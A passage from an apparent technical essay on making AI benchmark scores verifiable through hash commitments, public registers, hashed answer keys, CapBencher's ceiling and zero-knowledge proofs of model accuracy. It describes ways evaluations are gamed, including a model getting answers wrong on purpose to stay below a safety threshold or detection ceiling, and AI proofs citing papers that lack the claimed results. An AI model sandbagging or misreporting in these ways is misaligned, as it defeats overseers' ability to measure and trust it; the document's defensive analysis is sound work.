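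| Way of opening | Who can judge the tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| In full, with the result | Everyone | All 40 tasks are spent at once |
| On a schedule | Everyone, after a delay | Readers have to wait, and the tasks are spent in the end |
| To an auditor only | The auditor | The public has to trust the auditor |
| By random sample | Everyone, for the opened tasks | The opened tasks are spent, and nobody checks the rest |

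A schedule works well when the secret loses value over time. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal the documents behind their hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the affected party. Anthropic's dashboard discloses each entry in stages. It first shows only the hash and the date, then adds the status and severity once the company has reported the flaw, and names the software project only when the disclosure period ends. A benchmark developer could publish the grader after six months and the tasks after two years, if it had committed to each with a separate salted hash.

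The developer may fail to open the commitment on the promised day. Timelock encryption can let others open it without the developer's further cooperation. The developer encrypts the salt and the manifest so that a future drand value is the key, and publishes the encrypted file. When the drand network releases that value, anyone can decrypt the file.

With timelock encryption, the network's computers can produce the key early if enough of them collude, and the file may never open if the network closes before the date. The League of Entropy launched a network called fastnet, which supported timelock encryption, in March 2023. It then found a technical fault, and by October it was planning to shut fastnet down in early 2024. A benchmark locked on fastnet until 2025 would probably have stayed locked. Readers also cannot tell before the date whether the encrypted file contains the manifest or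 random bytes.

Opening the commitment to an auditor instead of the public keeps the tasks usable for longer. The auditor receives the salt, the manifest and the task folders, recomputes the hashes, and publishes a judgement but not the tasks. The developer cannot show a hard task set to one auditor and an easy one to another, because both can compare what they received with the same c. The public must still trust the auditor's judgement, as it does with METR's reviews of Anthropic, but the commitment makes that judgement easier to test if the tasks are later published, because readers can then see exactly what the auditor approved.

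### Opening a random sample

With a Merkle tree, the developer can open some tasks and keep the others secret. If the developer chose which tasks to open, it would pick its best ones, so the choice has to be random and made after the commitment. A later beacon value can determine which tasks are opened. If the developer refuses to open a chosen task, readers should count that task as defective.

Suppose 4 of the 40 tasks are defective, with tests that accept any answer. They would contribute 20 automatic passes to the 200 runs, or 10 points of the 62% score. The developer opens 10 tasks at random and leaves 30 closed. The first defective task is among the closed ones with probability 30/40. If it is, 29 of the other 39 tasks are closed, so the second is among them with probability 29/39, and so on. The sample misses all four with probability

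(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30.

If the developer opens 20 tasks, the probability falls to 0.05. The table gives the chance of missing every defective task for other cases.

| Defective tasks out of 40 | 5 opened | 10 opened | 20 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Ten clean tasks are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out 10 or more defective tasks in the set, but not 9. Twenty clean tasks rule out 5 or more.

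Sampling suits large benchmarks better because the chance of finding defective tasks depends much more on how many tasks the developer opens than on what share of the benchmark they make up. If a tenth of the tasks are defective, the developer would have to open 27 tasks out of 40, but only about 44 out of 4,000, to have less than a 1% chance of missing every defective task. With 40 tasks, it makes more sense to open all of them to an auditor and perhaps 5 or 10 to the public.

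Opening only a sample of the tasks also leaves the developer with a usable benchmark. After opening 10 tasks, the developer can test the next model on the remaining 30 and, if it kept the result of every run, recalculate the old model's score on the same 30.

### Many commitments, one opening

A developer can still mislead readers with a correctly dated and fully opened commitment. Suppose it prepares eight sets of 40 sound tasks, timestamps a manifest for each, tests its model on all eight and opens only the set with the highest score. If the model averages 62% over many such sets, with a standard deviation of about 6 points between sets (roughly what the spread of results in the running example implies), the highest of eight scores will average about 70%. A developer that wanted to stay under a safety threshold could open the lowest-scoring set instead.

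Todd gives a simpler version of this trick. Someone who foresees a dispute over what a colleague said in an online chat can timestamp two conflicting chat logs. A year later, they can show only the log in which the colleague said X, with a valid timestamp from the time of the chat.

A developer can commit to many different results separately and later open only the one it prefers. A stronger hash function does not prevent this, because each hash matches only one file, unlike in the twelve MD5 predictions, where one hash matched twelve files. Timestamping services don't reveal it either. OpenTimestamps merges many users' hashes into one transaction, and RFC 3161 forbids authorities from naming the requester in the token. Both practices are sensible for ordinary users, but they prevent outsiders from counting a developer's commitments.

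The remedy is one public register for all of a developer's benchmark commitments. Each entry contains a sequence number, the hash c, the hash of the previous entry and the date on which the developer will open it. On that date, the developer must open the entry or explain why it won't, for instance because the grader broke and it abandoned the test. If the register has eight entries and the developer has opened only number 5, everyone can see that seven are unopened. Readers can then assume the worst about each unexplained entry: a low score if the developer is advertising the model, or a high one if it claims the model is under a safety threshold.

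Anthropic's dashboard already follows part of this rule. When the company withdraws a commitment, the dashboard keeps the hash and date on the list and marks the entry as withdrawn. The company would still need independent timestamps to prove that it had not added or removed entries later.

Keeping the register in a public log would help with this, but only if somebody reads it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a program that monitors Rekor and alerts software maintainers when a new signature appears for their package. A watchdog group could use a similar program to follow a developer's register and flag overdue entries.

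A developer can still test privately on eight sets and register only the best one afterwards, or let a contractor keep some of the commitments. Readers can ignore any result that isn't in the register, but they cannot see tests that were never registered.

### Logging every agent, and holding the system in escrow

Commitments could extend from the benchmark to the systems that run it. In a 2026 internet forum thread, *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, one participant considered how an AI company could prove that its record of an incident is genuine. The company might publish hashes of its agents' trajectories (the full inputs and outputs of a run) almost as soon as they happen. If an incident later became public, the company could show that it had not rewritten the record.

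The participant did not recommend this, partly because the hashes might reveal other information. Their number would show how much AI labour a company uses, and a drop at night or at weekends would suggest how closely people supervise it. In reply, someone proposed keeping one private log of all events and publishing a commitment to it every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. Outsiders would see a steady stream of values and could infer nothing about activity from it. To disclose an incident, the company would open one part of the log and give a zero-knowledge proof that this part belonged to the log and that the company had only ever added to the log.

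At that rate the company would publish about 1.7 million values a day, or 55 megabytes if each is 32 bytes, which is easy to store. Proving statements about the hidden log may be harder. The design in the thread came from ChatGPT, and nobody there reported building it. For a benchmark, one commitment a minute would probably be enough to stop a developer from rewriting failed runs after grading them.

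The log also doesn't prove that its contents are complete or genuine. A company could plant a false trajectory and reveal it later, or run some agents on machines that don't write to the log. The participant who raised the idea thought that a company would have to announce the logging in advance and have a third party check that it works as described. For the developer with 40 tasks, the third party would have to confirm that the model couldn't attempt a task outside the log, because otherwise the developer could still make 20 attempts and log only 5.

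The other idea is to place a copy of the deployed AI system in escrow, where a third party holds it until a condition is met. The company would first publish a hash of each version of the system as part of that version's name, and record its safety tests in full inside an enclave. It would then deposit the matching system and commit in advance to when it will be released, for example once public models outperform it in every area of risk the company tracks. After the release, outsiders could check the system against the old hash and rerun the old tests.

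Releasing the escrowed weights would give stronger evidence than opening the tasks alone, since a reader could repeat the whole benchmark on the original model. But by the time the system is safe to release, the company will have sold it for months or years and may have replaced it several times. Release also depends on someone deciding that public models are ahead in every area, and the company can dispute that decision. Meanwhile, the escrow holder has a copy of weights that thieves and foreign governments would like to steal. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several holders would reduce that danger, but if too many holders lost their parts, nobody could decrypt the weights.

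## Publishing questions while hiding the answers

While a benchmark stays sealed, only the developer can run it. If the benchmark's author publishes the questions and keeps only the answers secret, anyone with access to a model can test it, and critics can see how hard the questions are. Model developers can study the questions too, but they have no answer key to train on. Grading is difficult because the tester has to find out whether the model's answer is right without seeing the correct one.

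### Storing answers like passwords

A well-run website doesn't keep its users' passwords. It keeps a hash of each one, hashes whatever the user types at the next login, and compares the two. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed grading AI models in the same way on subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, where an ordinary answer key would double as a manual. The protocol needs several experts and an auditor:

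1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes each answer with its question as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way and send them back.
3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered and every question on which the hashes disagree.
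4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. Anyone can then hash a model's answers and count the matches.

The auditor can therefore check, without reading any answers, that the experts agree. But the answers must match character for character. In SMILES, a notation chemists often use to write molecular structures as lines of text, "CCO" and "OCC" both stand for ethanol. The two strings have unrelated hashes, so a question about ethanol would have to specify one standard form. The third step removes many questions that fail to do this, but it also removes any question that only one expert can answer, and those may cover the most dangerous knowledge.

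The salt gives less protection here than in a commitment to a secret task set, because it has to be public for testers to compute the hashes. It stops an attacker from hashing a list of chemical names once and looking up the answers to every question in the same table, but the attacker can still hash the whole list again for any one question.

Bricman's defence against such guessing is a deliberately slow hash function. He estimates that Argon2id, a function for storing passwords, takes about a minute per hash on one processor core if it makes 128 passes over 100 MiB of memory. At that rate, trying every possible answer to one question would take:

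| Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
| 1 billion | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |

A graphics card that computes ten billion plain SHA-256 hashes a second would try all billion guesses in a tenth of a second. The memory requirement also makes graphics cards less useful to an attacker, since a card with 80 GB has room for fewer than 800 guesses at a time. Honest testers must do the same computation for each answer, so grading one attempt at 1,000 questions takes about 17 hours on one core.

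Slow hashing is much weaker against an attacker with a good language model. If the model ranks the right answer among its first 100 guesses, the attacker needs at most 100 minutes, however many chemicals exist. Bricman concedes this but replies that a model that can narrow the options that far already contains part of the knowledge. That is a fair point about measuring risk, but the attacker still learns the answer. A tester can inflate a score the same way, by trying 100 answers per question and reporting the one that matched.

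He also considered revealing only how many answers are right, without showing which. An attacker could still work out the answers by changing one at a time and watching whether the total changed. Adding harmless questions as decoys would force attackers to divide their effort across more questions, but it would also make the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions concern dangerous knowledge, a model could score 90% while getting every one of those wrong.

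### Proving an answer correct without showing it

Bricman's protocol doesn't stop a developer from deliberately overstating or understating its score. He suggested that zero-knowledge proofs might one day certify the whole test, including the model's calculations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use these proofs more narrowly in *P4Bench*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They publish the problems, and each model provider submits a zero-knowledge proof that it has a correct answer.

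They tried this on two kinds of problem whose answers are easy to check. A satisfiability problem asks which variables to set to true and which to false so that a long formula is true. Fifty variables allow about 10^15 combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. A discrete logarithm problem might ask for a number x such that 5^x leaves remainder 8 when divided by 23. The answer is 6, because 5^6 = 15,625 = 679 × 23 + 8. With a prime hundreds of digits long in place of 23, checking x is still quick, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it on an ordinary computer.

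Neither kind of problem needs a stored answer key, because an answer can be checked against the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues write this check as a circuit, a fixed list of simple arithmetic steps. The provider then uses a zk-SNARK (a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check) to show that it knows an input the circuit accepts. The circuit stays small because it doesn't include the model's calculations. Zhao and colleagues report that their tests separated stronger leading language models from weaker ones, and that making and checking the proofs remained practical.

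The proof shows that the provider has a correct answer, but the provider could have obtained it without the model. Programs for solving satisfiability problems have existed for decades, and a formula small enough for a language model to solve by reasoning is probably easy for one of them. Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, ran an ordinary constraint solver on the formal versions of 600 logic puzzles to check his grading code. The solver got every puzzle right, while the best of 25 language models fully solved about 80%. A dishonest provider could submit a solver's answers under its model's name, or train the model on them before the test. *P4Bench* is therefore contamination-proof only in the sense that its proofs leak no answers to anyone else. They don't show what the provider's model was trained on.

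EnigmaForge generates new puzzles from random seeds, so it doesn't need secret answers. Its software proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a tester can produce a fresh set whenever an old one has leaked. Eisner acknowledges that a developer could still train a model on the generator's output and overfit to its style.

Even within satisfiability, proving that a formula has no solution can be much harder than proving that it has one. The provider has to prove that every combination fails, instead of showing that it knows one that works, and such a proof can be very long. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) builds on ZKUNSAT, an earlier protocol that shows a step-by-step proof of this kind is valid without revealing it. ZKUNSAT was the first practical protocol for this purpose, but it is less efficient than checking the same proof in the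 open.

### A ceiling that only leaked answers can break

*CapBencher*, a paper at the main ICML conference in 2026, takes a different approach to leaks. Its method is to publish a partly random answer key, so that a model that has memorised the key can be detected.

Suppose a benchmark question is to compute 17 × 23 and then add either 0 or 1, so that both 391 and 392 are correct. The benchmark's author tosses a coin to choose which one to publish as the official answer. A model that can multiply will match it about half the time, and greater skill won't improve on that. A reader who sees 392 in the key also can't tell whether the product is 391 or 392. The ceiling on expected accuracy, called the Bayes accuracy, is 50% when every question has two equally likely answers and 25% when it has four.

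On 100 such questions, a perfect model without leaked answers would average 50 matches. It would score at least 65 less than 0.2% of the time, so a score of 65 is strong evidence that the model, or the people who selected it, had used the answer key. Smaller benchmarks need a higher match rate to reveal a leak. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1% requires a threshold of 28 matches (70%) on 40 questions, but only about 54% on 1,000.

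The same test works for benchmarks with private answer keys. A developer that submits many versions of its model to an organiser and keeps the best can overfit to the hidden answers using only the scores, and enough overfitting would also push a score over the ceiling. *CapBencher* reports detecting overfitting accurately across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods, without access to the models' inner workings.

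A model that has memorised some of the official answers can still score below the ceiling. For example, a model that can solve 40% of the questions would match 20% of the key. If it has also memorised the official answers to 30% of the questions, its score rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, which is more than double its score without memorisation but still below the ceiling. A developer that knows about the ceiling could also have its model get some answers wrong on purpose to stay below it.

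The random key also reduces precision. According to the paper, models keep the same ranking, but two models with true scores of 80% and 70% would score 40% and 35%. Telling them apart as reliably as before would take roughly five times as many questions.

### Ten research problems and an encrypted file

All these schemes would struggle with research mathematics. In *First Proof*, released in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished work and posted the encrypted answers online. One question asks whether a certain inequality holds for every pair of polynomials whose roots are all real. A hash of the answer "yes" or "no" would hide nothing, and a model could guess it anyway. The mathematicians wanted the proof, and their own proofs were each up to about five pages long.

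Encryption hid the answers from the models, but it doesn't necessarily stop an author from switching the answers later. With some ciphers, a dishonest author can prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to different texts under different keys. This hardly mattered here, because other mathematicians could check the published proofs. A benchmark whose readers can't check the answers themselves should also publish a commitment to those answers.

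The eleven mathematicians released their solutions on 13 February, about a week after the questions. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions at midnight Pacific time, as 14 February began. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. The company had also thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

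The model was still in training during the test. It solved problems 9 and 10 at first, and later versions solved more. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI disclosed all this and admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. A developer can prove that its attempts predate the release of the answers by publishing a timestamped hash of the attempts while the answers are still encrypted.

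Across all participants, AI models solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. Some of the submitted proofs were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much of the work the AI had done alone.

For the second batch, the organisers gave up the open format. They kept ten new problems private, ran four AI systems on their own cloud account between 28 May and 1 June, and allowed no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). About 30 expert referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution got at least two reports. Seven problems received at least one passing solution. The referees often found that the systems had worked out the routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest ones superficially,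 sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A grading program that looked for the expected steps could easily have passed such a proof.

The organisers published the problems, solutions and referee reports in June. They kept the public format for an informal experiment on a few separate problems, starting with two on 17 June whose solutions would follow a week later. They also planned a third formal batch for August to October.

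A program can also check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. *FormalProofBench* gives models graduate-level problems and requires answers in Lean, one such language. The best model solved 33.5% of them. Automatic checking removes the need for referees, but somebody has to translate each problem into Lean first, and a mistake in the translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

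### Which of the 40 tasks would qualify

Hashmarks and *CapBencher* need an answer short enough to compare with a key, and *P4Bench* needs one that a small program can check. First Proof did without either and needed expert readers instead. Suppose the developer's 40 secret tasks fall into five groups (an invented division, like the tasks themselves):

| Task | Number | Answer | Could the developer publish the question and hide the answer? |
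|---|---|---|---|
| Find the code change that broke a training run | 6 | One of 5,000 changes | Yes, but one core could test every guess in 3.5 days |
| Calculate a statistic from supplied data | 4 | A 12-digit number | Yes |
| Write code that passes a fixed set of tests | 12 | A program, with many correct versions | Not with a hash; with a proof, if the tests can run inside a circuit |
| Make training code faster | 10 | A program and its running time | Only if the score counts operations instead of seconds |
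| Run an experiment and explain the result | 8 | A written report | No, because experts have to read it |

Ten tasks would work with hashed answers and could also use *CapBencher*'s method, for example by asking the model to add the letter A or B to the end of each answer. The next 12 have answers that a program can check, but the program would have to run a whole test suite, which takes far more steps than checking a formula. For the speed-up tasks, a proof can cover the number of operations a program performs, but not how many seconds it takes on a particular machine.

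At 5 runs each, the last 8 tasks would produce 40 written reports for every model tested, about as many documents as First Proof's referees graded in its second batch. Dropping these tasks would make the benchmark easy to publish and grade, but the score would no longer measure whether the model can plan an experiment and interpret the result. Publishing the questions would also expose any information they contain about the developer's internal research.

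## Proving that a hidden model earned the score

Two commitments fix which tasks and which weights the developer used, but outsiders still have to trust the developer's claim that the 200 runs produced 124 passes. A zero-knowledge proof can replace that trust. To make one, the developer writes the claim as an exact statement about secret data, then proves that every calculation between the weights and the score was done correctly.

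### The statement

In words, the developer claims:

*I know weights W matching the commitment C_W and tasks T matching the commitment C_T, such that running W on T and applying the grader G gives the score s.*

In symbols, it knows W, T and two salts, r_W and r_T, for which

C_W = Commit(W, r_W),  C_T = Commit(T, r_T)  and  G(Run(W, T), T) = s.

The grader takes T as an input because the task files contain the correct answers or the tests. Cryptographers call the secret values the witness.

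| Term | If the tasks are secret | If the tasks are public |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W and their salt | Secret | Secret |
| Intermediate values inside the model | Secret | Secret |
| The model's answers | Secret | Secret or public, as the developer prefers |
| Tasks T | Secret, with a salt | Public, with no salt |
| Weight commitment C_W | Public | Public |
| Task commitment C_T | Public | Not needed |
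| Architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) | Public | Public |
| Grader G and score s | Public | Public |

When the tasks are public, the verifier supplies them herself, and the statement to prove is shorter, "I know weights W matching C_W such that running W on these tasks and applying G gives s". *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a statement of this kind for language models. The architecture, test sequences, weight commitment and a claimed value are public. The claimed value is a measure of how well the model meets its training objective, not a grade for its answers.

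*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) also allows the reverse case, with hidden inputs and public weights. An evaluator with private tasks could use it to prove how an openly released model performed. In each case, the proof computes and publishes a hash of the hidden data, which ties the calculation to a commitment. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) covers the case of a model developer who has to prove performance on private data from several outside testers. It combines zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

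When the model is an agent, a run includes the scaffold, the token limit, the random seeds and everything the tools send back. If the proof covered only the model's calculations, a dishonest developer could insert the solution into a fake tool reply and let the model copy it. The early systems avoided this problem because they handled models that take one input and give one output.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

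A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. Soundness guards against the verifier accepting a false statement.

Ordinary soundness is too weak here because it only guarantees that suitable weights exist. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, and even a small model has vastly more possible weight settings, so for any C_W some weights almost certainly match it and score 100%, even though nobody could find them. The statement therefore begins with "I know", and the developer needs a proof with knowledge soundness. This means that if a prover can convince the verifier, an efficient procedure with full access to the prover's program could extract weights that match C_W and earn the claimed score.

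A proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the secrets could have produced a convincing imitation of everything the verifier sees. In the example of the red and green balls, the verifier knows each time whether she swapped them, so she could write down 20 correct answers without the prover's help. The real answers therefore teach her nothing except that the colours differ. With a benchmark, readers still learn the score and the architecture because both are part of the public statement.

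These definitions describe the mathematics on paper, and flaws in proof systems and their code have let false statements pass.

### Whole numbers and linked layers

Neural networks calculate with decimals, but proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. The developer therefore multiplies every decimal by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95 and an input of 1.5 becomes 384. Their product, 36,480, includes the scale twice, so the developer divides it by 256 and gets 142 with a remainder of 128. Dividing 142 by 256 converts it back to a decimal, 0.5547, which is close to the exact product of 0.555.

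Arithmetic modulo a prime has no rounding operation, so to divide 36,480 by 256 and round down, the prover supplies the quotient, 142, and the remainder, 128. The proof checks that 142 × 256 + 128 = 36,480 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255.

The proof therefore applies to a rounded copy of the model. South and colleagues found that the copy's outputs can differ from the original's by a few percent when the prover gives up accuracy to save computing resources. The developer can measure this difference before starting the compute-intensive part of the work. Language models need particular care because a small numerical change can alter one token and therefore everything the model writes afterwards. The developer should run the benchmark on the rounded copy and publish that score.

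The developer next commits to the values that pass between the layers. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), each layer's proof refers to one commitment for the layer's input and another for its output, and each layer's output commitment must match the next layer's input commitment. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could prove that each layer was computed correctly without using the previous layer's output as its input. Each layer must also use weights that match the published commitment.

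The choice of hash matters more here than it did for the manifest. A proof is a long list of equations, called constraints, and Wang estimates that SHA-256 adds about 25,000 of them, which is roughly the number needed for one 64-byte block. A model with 250,000 parameters of two bytes each fills about 7,800 blocks, so hashing its weights would need nearly 200 million constraints. In South and colleagues' tests, a single run of a model that size needed 9.4 million. Kang and colleagues use Poseidon, a hash function designed to need few constraints, and Wang keeps SHA-256 outside the layer proofs. A developer that expects to prove its score later should publish commitments in a suitable format before the first run, because it can't replace C_W afterwards without raising suspicion.

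### A sumcheck on four weights

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Suppose one artificial neuron has the weights 3, 4, 1 and 2 and receives the inputs 2, 1, 5 and 4. Its output is

3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23.

The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a sum is correct without the verifier adding up all its terms. The steps are the same whether the sum has four terms, which the verifier could easily add directly, or millions.

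First, label the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The lecture notes of ZKDL Camp, a cryptography course, show that the polynomial 3 − 2X₁ + X₂ takes the values 3, 4, 1 and 2 at these positions. The polynomial 2 + 3X₁ − X₂ does the same for the inputs. The sum therefore adds up the values of

g(X₁, X₂) = (3 − 2X₁ + X₂)(2 + 3X₁ − X₂)

at the four positions. The two parties work modulo 101, so −53 and 48 count as the same number.

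1. The prover claims that the sum is 23. It adds over X₂ only and sends the result, g₁(X₁) = g(X₁, 0) + g(X₁, 1) = 10 + 15X₁ − 12X₁².
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 10 + 13 = 23. She picks a random number, say 3, and calculates g₁(3) = −53.
3. The prover sets X₁ to 3 and sends g₂(X₂) = g(3, X₂) = −33 + 14X₂ − X₂².
4. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −33 − 20 = −53. She picks another random number, say 10, and calculates g₂(10) = 7.
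5. She evaluates g(3, 10) directly. The weight polynomial gives 3 − 6 + 10 = 7, the input polynomial gives 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, and their product is 7, so she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims 24. The true g₁ would fail the first check, so the prover sends 10 + 16X₁ − 12X₁² instead, which passes because 10 + 14 = 24. At the random point 3, this polynomial gives −50 instead of the true value, −53. The prover now needs a polynomial that matches −50, so it sends −33 + 17X₂ − X₂², which passes the second check. At the next random point, 10, this polynomial gives 37, but the verifier calculates g(3, 10) = 7 and rejects the claim.

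The prover avoids detection only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the verifier's random point. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives a general upper bound on the chance of this: the sum of the degrees divided by the number of possible challenges. In this example, the bound is (2 + 2)/101, or about 4%. Real systems choose each challenge from at least 2^128 numbers, which makes the chance negligible.

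The longer the sum, the more work the verifier avoids. A sum over v variables has 2^v terms, but the verifier needs only v rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, according to ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise these methods. A sum of 4,096 terms therefore takes 12 rounds. The prover's work is only a constant factor greater than computing the sum.

The same method can check a whole matrix product. Suppose A and B are matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, and the prover claims that their product is C. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier instead turns each matrix into a polynomial, as with the four weights, picks a random point (r, s), and asks for a sumcheck on

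C(r, s) = Σₖ A(r, k) × B(k, s),

where k runs over 4,096 positions. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ at the random point.

In the last step of the small example, the verifier calculated the value of the weight polynomial herself, which she can't do if the weights are secret. Instead, the prover uses a polynomial commitment to prove the committed polynomial's value at one point without revealing the whole polynomial. But even that value leaks information about the weights. If the verifier learns that the weight polynomial equals 7 at (3, 10), she has one equation in four unknown weights, and four such equations from separate proofs could reveal them all. The polynomials g₁ and g₂ leak information too. The zero-knowledge version of the protocol hides these values with random numbers that the prover commits to beforehand.

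### Lookup tables for the other steps

Some steps in a network aren't sums of products. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative number with zero. Language models also use softmax, which turns scores into probabilities with exponentials and a division. Provers usually handle such steps by publishing a table of permitted input-output pairs and proving that every pair in the calculation appears in it.

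For ReLU on the numbers from −2 to 2, the table contains (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose a layer produces the pairs (2, 2), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). The prover commits to the number of times it used each row: twice for (2, 2), once for (−1, 0) and never for the rest. It then combines each pair into a single number with a random multiplier, and proves that

Σᵢ 1/(X − pᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

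at a random X, where the p values are the layer's pairs, the t values are the table's rows, and the m values are the counts. A false pair such as (−1, 5) would add a fraction on the left that nothing on the right could match, so the equation would fail for almost every X. South and colleagues use a lookup method of this type.

Wang's tables have 65,536 rows, and each lookup takes one constraint. For GELU, a function similar to ReLU but smoother, the average relative error is 0.026%. Across six combinations of model and text collection, the tables changed perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. This result is reassuring for short texts, but it doesn't directly measure whether a long agent run would still choose the same tokens.

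### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

In the protocols described so far, the verifier sends a random number in every round. A developer that wants to convince the public can't run these rounds separately with each reader. The MIT lecture notes on cryptographic proofs point out that in many protocols the verifier sends only random numbers and keeps nothing secret. A hash function can supply those numbers in the verifier's place, a technique called the Fiat-Shamir transform.

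The developer hashes C_W, C_T, s, the commitments to the intermediate values and the first polynomial, g₁, to get the first challenge. It then hashes all of this with g₂ to get the second challenge, and so on. The finished proof is a file, and a reader checks it by recomputing the hashes. The developer can't choose g₁ to suit the challenge because any change to g₁ changes the challenge. The hash has to cover the whole statement for the same reason. If it left out s, a dishonest developer could fix the challenges first and then look for a false score that fits them.

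However, a cheating prover can now test false proofs in private. In the example modulo 101, where each attempt has up to a 4% chance of success, it could keep changing its false polynomial and would probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. With 2^128 possible challenges and a 12-round sumcheck, the total chance of success would be below one in a trillion even after 2^80 attempts. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, convincing proofs of false statements may exist, but finding one would require breaking a hard cryptographic problem.

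### Early accuracy proofs

In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Zhang, Fang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a hidden decision tree, a model that sorts each case through a series of simple comparisons. The tree had 1,029 nodes on 23 levels. Proving its accuracy on 5,000 samples took 250 seconds, and the proof was about 287 kilobytes.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, built one of the early proof systems for convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. They designed a sumcheck protocol for this operation. As networks grow, the prover's extra work for a convolution increases more slowly than the work of computing the convolution. For VGG16, a network with 16 layers and 15 million parameters, their system proved one prediction in 88.3 seconds, 1,264 times faster than earlier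 schemes, and the verifier checked the proof in 59.3 milliseconds.

Liu and colleagues extended the method to prove the same network's accuracy on 20 images. Each image changes the score by 5 percentage points, so the experiment showed that an accuracy proof was possible for a network of this size but revealed little about how good the network was.

Both papers suggest proving accuracy on a public dataset, which a dishonest developer could exploit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) did this with decision trees. They trained the trees on the correctly labeled test cases, plus slightly altered copies of those cases with wrong labels. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the test and below 30% on new cases from the same source. The developer could still have honestly proved the 99% score, and even that it had trained the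 model correctly on its data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack. For several of the six, they couldn't be sure because the papers lacked detail, but those papers mentioned tests on public data.

Their remedy is to have the developer commit to the model before the auditor draws the test cases at random. The developer makes the proof after the draw. Kang and colleagues had already proposed a version in which the developer commits to its model, the client commits to a test set, and both put a deposit in escrow. The client then reveals the test set, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

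This order helps only if someone else chooses the tasks. The developer in the running example wrote its own 40 tasks, so it could have trained on them before committing to the weights. An outside evaluator could draw 40 new ones, but that is a small sample. Luck and colleagues let the auditor accept a measured error rate up to δ above the target, and they guarantee that the true rate is at most 2δ above the target. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 2e^(−2nδ²) for n test cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, the chance is below 0.001, and the true error rate is at most 4 percentage points above the target. With 40 cases, the same confidence requires δ = 0.31, and the guarantee is nearly worthless because it allows an error rate 62 points above the target.

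### A general system from 2024

The early systems handled particular types of model. South and colleagues built one that accepts any model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and tested it on eight models. It works in four steps:

1. The software converts the model into a list of constraints and produces two files, a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
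2. The developer runs the model on the benchmark in the ordinary way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. It makes a proof for each input-output pair. The proof contains a hash of the weights, which shows that every answer came from the same model.
4. It combines the proofs into a package that supports the published score.

The system records a running total for each sum and proves each step, rather than using sumcheck. For the neuron above, the totals would be 6, 10, 15 and 23, with one constraint for each new product.

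It also relies on a trusted setup, a file of public parameters that someone creates from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. South and colleagues take their file from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is secure if at least one contributor destroyed their share of the secret. Wang's system doesn't need a trusted setup.

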